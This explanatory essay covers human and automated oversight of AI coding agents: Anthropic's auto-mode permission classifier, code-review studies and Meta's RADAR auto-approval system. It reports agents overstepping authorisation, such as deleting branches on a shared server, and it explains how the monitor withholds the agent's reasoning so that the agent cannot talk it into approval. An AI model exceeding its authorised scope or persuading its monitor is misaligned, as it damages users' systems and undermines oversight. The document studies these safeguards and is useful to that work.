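Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action. Reading files and editing files inside the project skip this check, since neither is likely to do lasting damage. For other actions, the classifier sees what the user has written and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. A person who reads the agent's fluent reasons for a command can still be talked into approving it.

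Anthropic hired the 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they understood the work to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran.

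The testers blocked 13.6% of the 1,053 commands. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and approved 6 that the testers blocked.

Those counts also show that the testers would have added little as a second check. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that it blocked. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too, so the two checks would not fail independently.

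Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline looks like fading attention, but Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the planted command at random. If it didn't, the later group may have contained more people who clicked through prompts quickly, since they would reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue also cannot be the main problem, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start, and regular breaks might at best have restored them to that level.

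### Five thousand prompts

As in the vial test, a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, which here is the share of safe actions that the classifier blocks. Anthropic's August article does not give that rate, but its March article reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of the safe actions among 10,000 real actions from the company's staff.

Suppose a team's agents produce 5,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous. People who catch 13.6% would stop one or two. A classifier that catches 89% would stop about nine, and at the March rate it would also block 0.4% of the 4,990 safe commands, or about 20. The August experiment did not measure people's false alarms, but Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts, which would be 150 out of 5,000. Nearly all of those commands would be safe. Some of these rejections would not be mistakes, since a user may reject a safe command because it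 isn't what they wanted.

| Who decides | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 10 | Dangerous commands let through | Safe commands stopped, out of 4,990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, at the testers' average | 1.4 | 8.6 | about 149, if they reject 3% overall |
| Classifier, August catch rate and March false alarms | 8.9 | 1.1 | 20 |
| Classifier, March figures for both | 8.3 | 1.7 | 20 |
| Classifier's first stage alone, March figures | 9.3 | 0.7 | 424 |

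The last row shows the downside of more caution. The classifier has two stages. A quick filter examines every action that reaches the classifier and is set to block when in doubt, and a slower stage reviews the actions it blocks. In this example, the slower stage releases about 400 safe commands and one dangerous one. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the dangerous command would do.

False alarms are also less disruptive under auto mode than they may appear from the table. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route. The user gets a prompt only if the agent asks for permission or the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Manual approval interrupts someone 5,000 times, which takes almost seven hours at five seconds per prompt. At the testers' catch rate, that person would stop one or two dangerous commands.

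The example depends on a false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured in March on its own employees' work. If the rate elsewhere were 5%, the classifier would block about 250 safe commands, which would be a nuisance.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and an agent that needs fewer approvals can do more paid work. The company says business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. It also designed the experiment and built the classifier, which may have been especially good at recognising the kinds of danger its makers had in mind. Someone outside the company should repeat the experiment with other commands.

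The testers also had nothing to lose. An engineer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully than someone paid to finish exercises in a temporary environment. Evidence from real work partly answers this objection. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

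These users did own their work, but they also chose their mode, and people may choose manual approval because a task is dangerous. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more trivial incidents in auto mode, the share of serious ones would fall even if harm did not.

A test with one planted command differs greatly from daily work. Each tester gave a single answer, so 13.6% is the group's rate, and a few individual reviewers may be excellent. Real dangers are often less obvious than a "clearly dangerous" command and probably rarer than one per session, which should make them harder for people to catch. They can also be harder for the classifier. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user authorised, and it missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30%, so the 11%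 it missed in August doesn't prove that it improved.

The exact catch rate of 13.6% may therefore not apply to an engineer at a bank. But people working on their own systems would need a catch rate more than six times the testers' to match the classifier. The evidence on rare targets gives little reason to expect a rate that high from anyone who answers hundreds of prompts.

Anthropic has not tested a careful reviewer who has only a few prompts to answer. In March it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action by hand. In August it compared auto mode with an average user and concluded that the classifier was as safe or safer. The two statements are compatible because they concern different kinds of user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The software developer Simon Willison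 accepts that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier let 11% of the planted commands through.

Most users now start with the classifier. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode became the default on individual and team plans in August, and by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, except in a configuration meant for health data.

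### Which questions deserve a person's attention

Anthropic also cites the share of prompts that users approve, 97% in August and 93% in March, as a sign that many of them click by reflex. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment. If 10 commands in 5,000 are dangerous, a reviewer who stopped only those would approve 99.8%. Someone who rejected 3% of prompts at random would approve 97% and stop almost none of the dangerous ones. A team therefore can't tell good reviewers from bad ones by their approval rate, and the same problem affects silent approvals of pull requests. The team also has to know how many of the commands were dangerous, which is why Anthropic planted one.

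A high approval rate is poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, so a tool should not treat repeated approvals as permission to make the same decision next time.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval before it starts work, which shows that they don't approve everything. The rate doesn't prove that they read plans carefully, because a user can reject a safe plan in favour of a different approach.

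A plan might hold someone's attention better than a command because it comes up less often and the right answer is often in doubt. It also concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than any classifier. Rejecting a plan wastes little effort, because the work hasn't started.

The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues seem to care about the same things. Asked why they interrupted an agent, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Many wanted the agent to check with them before it touched critical code (65%) or when the instructions were ambiguous (57%).

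Ambiguity also weakens automatic checks. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently tested the checkers in three coding agents, including Claude Code. When a request did not state its limits, the checkers approved more than half of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. They approved far fewer when the limits were explicit.

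In one of Anthropic's own incidents, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. If a prompt had shown the deletion command, the user would have had to spot the danger in a line of code. A better question might have been "Do you mean only the branches on your own computer, or your colleagues' copies too?", which the user could have answered in a few seconds without scrutinizing the command.

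A classifier can also help people take the remaining questions seriously. In the example with 5,000 prompts, it blocks about 29 commands, nine of them dangerous. If a person reviewed those 29, nearly one in three would be dangerous, compared with one in 500 before. People find a far larger share of targets when targets are that common. But the reviewer would never see the one dangerous command the classifier let through and, as Bainbridge warned, would lose the practice that comes from handling routine cases.

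Teams could provide some of that practice by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands. Airports similarly insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of luggage and tell the screener afterwards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that planted targets helped people find rare ones in experiments with letters on a screen, whereas making people wait before they answered had not eliminated the problem in earlier studies. The benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones, so a developer who practised on fake deletion commands might get better at spotting deletions but still approve a command that sent the company's passwords to a stranger.

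## What the records show about human review of AI-written code

The records of ordinary code review can show what share of changes a person reviewed (coverage), and they offer clues to how closely the person examined each change (depth). Coverage can hold steady while depth falls, for example if reviewers still approve every change but skim the long ones. Unlike Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, these records can't give a miss rate.

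### One company's attempt to double its output

The most detailed record comes from a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company paid for coding tools and did not limit their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data on condition of anonymity and took no part in the analysis.

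Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues estimated how much of this came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using the tools. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading because the early adopters were already far more productive. To account for other changes at the time, such as pressure from the target, the researchers subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same, including 113 developers who never adopted it. If one developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI would be the rise from 22 to 30, or 36%.

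By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the method can't measure how much of it was due to AI. Other statistical methods gave smaller gains. By the end, about 90% of pull requests had the company's label for AI-written code.

### Where the extra changes went

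The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

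These are percentages of a growing total, so they make it look as if reviewers did less than before. The table converts them into numbers of changes. There were about 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025.

| What people did with the change | Early 2025, out of 100 | April 2026, out of 310 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
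| Approved it silently | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

Reviewers as a group commented on more changes than before, roughly in line with their growing numbers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. But only 26 of the 210 extra changes received a human comment. The other 184 were approved without comment or had no human review.

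Both the coverage and depth of human review therefore seem to have fallen. The share of human-reviewed changes with a written comment dropped from 44% to 31%. Careful reading had also become harder to fit in, because each reviewer faced about twice as many changes and the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly after reviewers began reading less, whereas one would expect it to rise if they had been catching many serious faults. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes more often than their other ones. In the week after an AI-written change merged, its developer was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, and about five points more likely to open a new feature. These developers were busier in general,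 with no sign that they were spending more of their effort on repairs.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Perhaps human reviewers had never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, which would fit the Google engineers' accounts of their own reviews. Or the automated reviewers may have caught those faults instead. The company's records can't show which explanation is right.

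The same figures are much weaker evidence that the code was as good as before. He and colleagues counted reverts without linking each one to the change it undid, so the count can't show whether AI-written changes failed more often than others. Their check on repairs covers only fixes by the same author within two weeks, so it misses faults that a colleague repairs or that nobody notices until later. Developers may also have given the AI safer work. The data don't measure outages or how hard the code will be to modify later.

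Even if the failure rate stayed constant, customers could see more faults as the number of changes rose. If 2% of changes are faulty, 100 changes contain two faulty ones and 310 contain about six.

### Why AI-written changes took longer to approve

After the mandate, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Human comments became rarer across the whole company over time, but AI-written changes still received about 9% more of them than comparable changes in the same month.

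He and colleagues attribute the delay to a review bottleneck, since AI speeds up writing code but not reviewing it. That can't be the whole explanation, because they compared changes from the same month, and a queue that delayed every change equally wouldn't create a difference between them. Something about the AI-written changes must have slowed them down. They may have been more complicated in ways their length doesn't reflect, or reviewers may have been warier of them.

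Reviewers say they are warier of AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of these, 61% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If some doubt remained, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause for 29%, twice the share for human-written changes. Respondents were also more likely to run AI-written code themselves or to rewrite part of it as a check.

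JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) gives a reason for this caution, based on design sessions with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43. A language model presents every line with the same apparent confidence, so any line could be wrong, and reviewers cannot practically read thousands of lines with equal care. JetBrains sells programming tools and proposes one that would mark the riskier passages, but the problem is real even if that tool doesn't work.

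Thorough review at the company had not returned to its earlier speed by 2026. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from the first saved work to the merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours, then fell to about 73 in 2026. Delays across all changes shrank again, mainly because fewer changes went through thorough review.

### More code, but few more releases

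A similar bottleneck may exist well beyond this company. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Developers who had adopted everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents made 180% more commits, which are small bundles of edits saved as they work. They opened about 150% more pull requests, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

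Most of the gain disappears after the pull request, which is where human review normally takes place. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes at each stage, so extra code achieves little unless people can also do more of the work that follows. Besides reviewing code, people have to test the whole product and decide when it is ready, and one release can contain any number of changes. The study therefore supports the idea that human work is a bottleneck, but it doesn't show that code review is the main one.

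Demirer and colleagues also found that four large app marketplaces together gained new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Faster code review would not have increased the number of users.

### Who reviews AI-written changes in public projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

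The choice of projects explains much of the apparent neglect of AI-written code. In projects that had received changes from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that people took part in reviewing 30.1% of 9,616 AI-written changes and 30.8% of 5,574 human-written ones.

The content of human comments differed more. About 26% of those on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Such an instruction counts as human participation even if the person hasn't judged the code. The records can also understate human attention, because Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, including any that a person had read and approved.

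In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed public projects over time and found that human review of agents' pull requests became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests by agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes.

But 40% of the agents' changes were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, compared with a corresponding figure of 21.5% for human-written changes. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Separation of duties supports treating the developer as the author, as GitHub's rules on required approvals do.

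### Why a gap can vanish under another weighting

The method of averaging matters just as much in a 2026 study by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers 224 organisations with public AI projects and compares pull requests merged in early 2024, before coding agents were common, with those merged from October 2025 to June 2026. In June 2026, people reviewed 79% of changes that showed no trace of AI use and 71% of those that did. Averaging the projects' review rates instead, with more weight given to projects with more regular contributors, produces 78% for both groups.

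An invented example shows how this can happen. Project A has 40 contributors and reviews 80% of its changes, whoever wrote them. Project B has two contributors and reviews 40%. Project A merges 900 ordinary changes and 100 AI-written ones, and project B merges 100 of each.

- Counting every change equally, people reviewed 760 of the 1,000 ordinary changes (76%) but only 120 of the 200 AI-written ones (60%).
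- Weighting the projects by contributors gives (40 × 80% + 2 × 40%) / 42, or about 78%, for both kinds.

Neither project treats AI-written code differently. The gap appears because project B, which reviews few changes of any kind, merges half of the AI-written changes. The simple count is the right measure of how much AI-written code enters these projects unreviewed. The weighted average is better for judging whether reviewers are more lenient towards AI, and it gives little sign that they review AI-written changes less often.

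These figures leave out 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. Their share of all merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%, while the share of their changes that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% by June 2026. Among projects active throughout the study, the review rate was still 44%, so much of the drop came from a changing mix of projects. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by the number of changes they merged and did not check how much AI they used.

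### Coverage without depth

Excluding those accounts, coverage stayed close to 80% for changes with no trace of AI. But human reviewers wrote fewer comments. In early 2024, they wrote about four per thousand lines of reviewed code. By June 2026, they wrote 1.8 on changes with no trace of AI (46% of the earlier rate) and 1.4 on changes with one (36%).

Much of the fall in comments per line comes from longer changes, though Bodkin and colleagues take it as a sign of reduced attention. Their data imply that the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600 for changes with no trace of AI, and to 770 for changes with one. Comments per reviewed change fell by only about a quarter for both kinds, from about 1.45 to 1.1. Some of the added lines may be repetitive or machine-generated and need little comment, and AI reviewers may now make the style comments that people used to make. Still,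 a reviewer who spends the same time on a change twice as long can give each line only half the attention.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 individuals who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, with 11,429 reviews in all. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%, though the median code change did not get bigger. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so review in these projects had not become more lenient in general.

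According to the paper, approval became a reflex as the workload grew. The reviewers may also have learned which jobs an agent does well, or how to instruct it better, in which case approving more with fewer comments would be sensible. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to plant faults in the code or count the bugs that each reviewer let through.

This result is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' own finding that unreviewed merges had become rarer, although they present the two as opposites. Their finding concerns whether changes were reviewed, while this result mainly concerns how thoroughly. A project could start requiring a review of every agent's change while its reviewers wrote less and less about each one.

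### Testing whether anyone understands the code

Because review comments are a poor measure of how deep a review went, Bodkin and colleagues propose questioning people directly. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors would choose a piece of work at an AI company and, at short notice, question the people responsible for it for about 90 minutes. The team could use AI to find and display code, but not to answer the questions. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause every release that depends on the work until the team fixed the problem.

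The paper illustrates this with a fictional program that runs experiments and automatically passes the best-scoring AI model to other teams. People had reviewed every pull request, and the team explained the design well. When the team's leader was asked what happened to a run that ended early, he or she said the program would leave it out. The program actually filled in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could beat finished ones. Nobody in the room knew whether this had already happened.

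Auditors would need to check only a sample. If a company could not explain a quarter of its work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance (1 − 0.75<sup>17</sup>) of finding at least one failure. If it could not explain 5%, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. No one has tried the method yet, and it tests understanding more than correctness, so a team could explain its code perfectly and still have overlooked a security hole.

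### The argument among practitioners

For the main part of their study, Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and took a random sample of 3,100 from the relevant ones written in 2025 and 2026. An AI model labelled the claims in the sample. The researchers then built a map, largely by hand, of 26 factors, such as review load and reviewers' skill, and 67 links between them. A common claim may still be false, especially as some of the writers sell review tools and some of the texts may be AI-written, so the map is more useful for finding out where people disagree than for judging which claims are true.

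The two sides of the debate disagree on fewer points than their tone suggests. Both say that agents produce code faster than people can read it and that overloaded reviewers skim. The map marks only three links as contested: how automated review affects code quality, how it affects security, and whether review policies make changes wait longer.

The best argument for giving up universal human review is that AI multiplies every developer's output, while the capacity to read it grows only with the number of reviewers. A team that insists on human approval for everything will therefore get approvals from people who haven't read the code, and will wrongly believe that someone checked it. AI reviewers also respond within minutes and don't get tired, which leaves people free to consider whether the software does what its users need. The point about capacity fits the company that He and colleagues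 studied well, since people commented on only about one in eight of its extra changes.

The strongest argument on the other side is that careful reading gives a team the knowledge it needs to review the next change and to repair the system when it breaks. AI-written code is hard to review because it often looks polished, which makes its faults harder to spot, and no human author can explain why it was written that way. A team that reads less gets worse at reading, and may be unable to resume proper review when it needs to. This damage would not show up in reverts within a few weeks. So far, though, the evidence in the map for this decline is testimony, and nobody has measured how quickly it happens or how hard it is to reverse.

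The capacity argument is a case against requiring people to read every change closely, not against human review altogether. Some of the practitioners would require human approval only for important changes, such as those to login systems or core data, and leave routine ones to automated checks. This would shorten the queue and let reviewers spend longer on each change they see, provided the team can tell in advance which changes are dangerous.

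## Sending only the riskier changes to a human

Under risk-based review, software picks out the changes that need a person's approval and approves the rest itself. Meta has handled hundreds of thousands of changes this way. PyTorch, an open-source toolkit for machine learning, now has a similar system for changes by its maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Code team also uses risk to decide which changes need human approval, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026).

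### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a change has a probability p of causing an incident, and the incident would cost L. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. A review costs c, including the delay, and catches a share d of the faults, so the expected cost with a review is c + p(1 − d)L. That is less than pL when

p × d × L > c.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports 305 serious incidents from 181,052 peer-reviewed changes in one part of Meta, a rate of 0.17%. If reviewers catch half of all harmful changes, the rate without review would have been about 0.34%. At $100 per review, reviewing an average change is then worthwhile if an incident costs more than about $59,000. For a change one-tenth as likely to cause an incident, the threshold is about $590,000. The catch rate and the $100 are assumptions, and few companies know either number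 for their own reviews.

Factories have long had a version of this rule from the quality expert W. Edwards Deming, which is to inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells his example of a television maker that tested every incoming circuit, at 30 cents each. A bad circuit cost $30 to fix later, so testing would have paid only if more than one circuit in 100 was bad. The actual share was 15 in 100,000, and the company wasted almost $18 on each television.

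Deming's answer is always to inspect everything or nothing, because parts from a stable process all have about the same chance of being bad. Papadakis, who analysed several manufacturing cases, stresses that this holds only if the factory monitors the process continuously. Code changes, however, can have very different values of p and L, so the same rule can lead to a review of a new way of charging credit cards but not of a corrected spelling mistake in a comment.

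The rule leaves out what the reviewer learns about the system and the value of having a second person who answers for the change. It also works badly for very large losses. If a change might cause a leak that costs $100 million, and the chance is somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million, a review that catches half of such faults is worth between $5,000 and $5. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well, so it is more sensible to always require human review for some kinds of code.

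### Careful review of some changes or quick review of all

The rule treats d as fixed, but a reviewer with too many changes to read will catch less in each. Adams and colleagues illustrate Meta's risk model with a version that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause an incident. Suppose a team has 1,000 changes, 10 of them harmful, and enough time to review 100 of them carefully. Suppose a careful review catches half of the harmful changes it covers. Apart from the 10% and 60%, these numbers are assumptions.

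The model flags 100 of the 1,000 changes, including six of the 10 harmful ones, and careful review catches three of those six, or 50%. If the reviewers instead spread the same time over all 1,000 changes, each change would get a tenth of the attention. To do as well, they would have to catch three of the 10 harmful changes, or 30%, which is 60% of the rate for careful review.

The 60% is only an illustration, and published measurements are lower. Abreu and colleagues used models to flag the riskiest 10% of changes. A simple statistical model caught 27.9% of the incidents, and a language model trained on Meta's past changes caught 42.3%. When the model is less accurate, hurried review of every change compares better with reviewing only the flagged ones.

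| How the team picks 100 changes | Harmful changes among them | Caught by careful review | Catch rate that hurried review of all 1,000 would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's illustration (60%) | 6.0 | 3.0 | 30% |
| Language model (42.3%) | 4.2 | 2.1 | 21% |
| Statistical model (27.9%) | 2.8 | 1.4 | 14% |
| At random | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5% |

Nobody has measured how much hurried reviewers of code catch. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the planted commands, which would be about the same as the statistical model's rate and below those of the other two. But judging a command is a different task from reading a code change. Flagging should also help reviewers by making harmful changes less rare among the changes they see. In Meta's illustration, six of the 100 flagged changes are harmful, compared with one in 100 overall.

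Even with the best model in the table, seven of the ten harmful changes get through, four of them without human review. Tests and staged rollout have to deal with those.

### How Meta scores risk

Meta developed its risk score for code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping season when the company used to stop most changes to avoid outages. Experts in each area listed the files they considered most important, and a change to any of them needed a justification or could not go ahead. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) applied these lists to past changes. The lists would have held back 27.3% of all changes and 38% of those that caused outages. A statistical model that scored whole changes would have caught 60.8% of the outage-causing changes while holding back the same number of changes overall.

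That kind of model uses about a dozen facts about a change, such as its size, the number of files it touches, whether those files have been involved in earlier incidents, and how experienced its author is. It doesn't read the code, so it can flag a change that only adds comments, which cannot cause an outage, because the file has been involved in earlier incidents.

The language model reads each change's code, title and test plan. Abreu and colleagues trained it on past changes labelled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if not. The risk score for a new change is the probability the model gives to the label 1. In a test on another part of Meta, the 10% of changes it scored as riskiest accounted for 39.4% of incidents, so it had learned something more general than which files tended to cause incidents.

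During the winter 2023 freeze, Meta used a statistical model to identify risky changes and held back only 16% of all changes. Engineers merged 42% more changes than in the previous year's freeze, and outages fell by 52%. Other improvements between the two winters may have contributed, but letting the safer changes through probably did little damage.

### The steps of RADAR

In a freeze, the score decided which changes had to wait. In RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, "diff" being Meta's word for a pull request), it helps decide which changes need no human reviewer. Meta built RADAR because the average developer was submitting 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, and the changes had about twice as many significant lines. A change written by an AI agent goes through these steps:

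1. RADAR identifies whether a person or a program wrote the change, and which program.
2. It sends some changes straight to people, including changes to open-source code, to code covered by US financial-reporting rules, and to code that requires additional reviews.
3. It checks the record of the runbook, the prepared set of instructions that the agent followed. Over the past 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents and had few reverts and few rejections by people. It must also have produced enough changes for the record to mean something.
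4. It compares the risk score with a threshold. By default only the safest 20% of changes pass, but for runbooks on an approved list the safest 50% do.
5. An AI reviewer reads the code and sorts every edit into categories. Safe ones include formatting, comments, added tests and the removal of unused code. Signs of risk include logic errors, security flaws and high complexity. The reviewer approves the change only if every edit is in a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
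6. Automated checks run on the change.
7. A daily cap limits how many changes each runbook can land, from 10 to 2,000.
8. The change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. If nobody does, it lands.

A change goes to a human reviewer if it fails any of the safety checks. Otherwise, it proceeds without waiting for approval, while people monitor the process and can intervene.

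The confidence threshold is less exact than it sounds, because a score of 8 out of 10 can be read as an 80% chance that the AI reviewer is right only if someone has compared its past scores with what happened. The requirement that every edit fall into a safe category probably does more to keep risky changes from skipping human review.

### Why the source of a change matters

Some of Meta's programs apply a fixed transformation, such as replacing an old command with its new name in thousands of files. These programs contain no language model, and their rules fully specify each edit. An engineer can therefore review the transformation once, and the changes it produces skip both the risk score and the AI reviewer. This resembles an operator's choice of a set point. However, an error in a rule will be repeated in thousands of places.

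A language model's edits depend on the surrounding code and on the model, so one good edit doesn't guarantee that the next will be good. RADAR therefore checks each change. It also treats each runbook separately, so Meta can block one with a history of reverts without blocking another that makes identical edits.

A clean record is stronger evidence when it covers more changes. A runbook that has landed 300 changes without an incident could still have a true incident rate as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above Meta's earlier average of 0.17% would take almost 1,800 changes without an incident.

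Human-written changes face a stricter default threshold, which only the safest 5% pass, because a runbook does one narrow job repeatedly, while a person's changes can range from fixing a typo to redesigning a database. RADAR also checks the author. For example, interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days, and every author must belong to an on-call rotation, so that someone is responsible for responding if the change breaks something.

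This path allows deferred review, in which a human-written change that passes the checks can land immediately and a colleague reads it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, and a change that also meets those needs no human review. The author can always choose to wait for human review before landing the change. Under the cost rule, deferral removes the delay from c, but a reviewer who finds a fault afterwards can prevent only the part of L that hasn't happened yet.

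Sending all AI-written code to human reviewers would be a cruder way to sort changes, and probably a worse one. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them and found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to contain such a change. The agents may have had easier work, but AI authorship alone is evidently a weak sign of risk. Reviewers treat it as a stronger sign. In a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 85% of respondents were willing to accept, without asking for more explanation, a documentation update that had passed its automated tests if a person had written it, compared with 67% if an AI had.

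### Results at Meta

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. The landed changes were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. The median time a change spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower than under human review.

The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publishing a change to closing it, but a duration can't fall by more than 100%. This most likely means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, in which case the reduction was about 77%. If they took 3.3 times as long, it was about 70%.

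RADAR is designed to select safe changes, so its safety ratios do not show that human review is unnecessary. In the test by Abreu and colleagues, which predates RADAR, the half of changes that the language model ranked as safer caused only 11.5% of the incidents, about an eighth as many as the riskier half. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and favours edits that don't alter what the program does. A team that picked out such changes and approved them without further checks would also see a far lower incident rate among them than among its other changes.

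Adams and colleagues calculate the rates from all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including the more than a third that it did not land. If all the incidents came from changes that it did land, the incident rate for those would be 1.6 times as high, which is still only about a thirtieth of the rate for other changes.

The reason for the low rate hardly matters for Meta's own decision. If other changes still cause incidents 0.17% of the time, these changes, at a fiftieth of that rate, cause about one incident per 30,000. With the same assumptions as before ($100 for a review that catches half of the faults), reviewing them would pay only if an average incident cost more than about $6 million. The results are therefore decent evidence for leaving this group of changes to software, but little evidence about the changes that RADAR sends to people.

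According to a footnote in the paper, experts at Meta examined all the production incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the wording is ambiguous. The experts judged with hindsight and worked for the company that built the system. A better test would send a random half of the changes that passed every filter to human reviewers and compare the outcomes with the other half. Incidents are so rare that even 300,000 changes might yield only about ten, so the comparison would have to use reverts or planted faults.

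### Comparing low-risk changes with each other

The web-hosting company Vercel came closer to a fair comparison. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a language model that labels each change as high or low risk. The model is supposed to label changes to logins, payments, security and infrastructure as high risk, and a person must always review these. Vercel first ran the model silently and corrected it for about three weeks. It then showed engineers the labels, and only after that let the system approve low-risk changes.

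Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that merged without review and two of the 513 that people did review. Since both groups had the low-risk label, the comparison avoids much of the selection bias that makes Meta's ratios hard to interpret. Some remains, because engineers chose which changes to have reviewed and may have picked the ones that worried them. The numbers are also small, and zero reverts in 671 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%, higher than the reviewed group's 0.4%.

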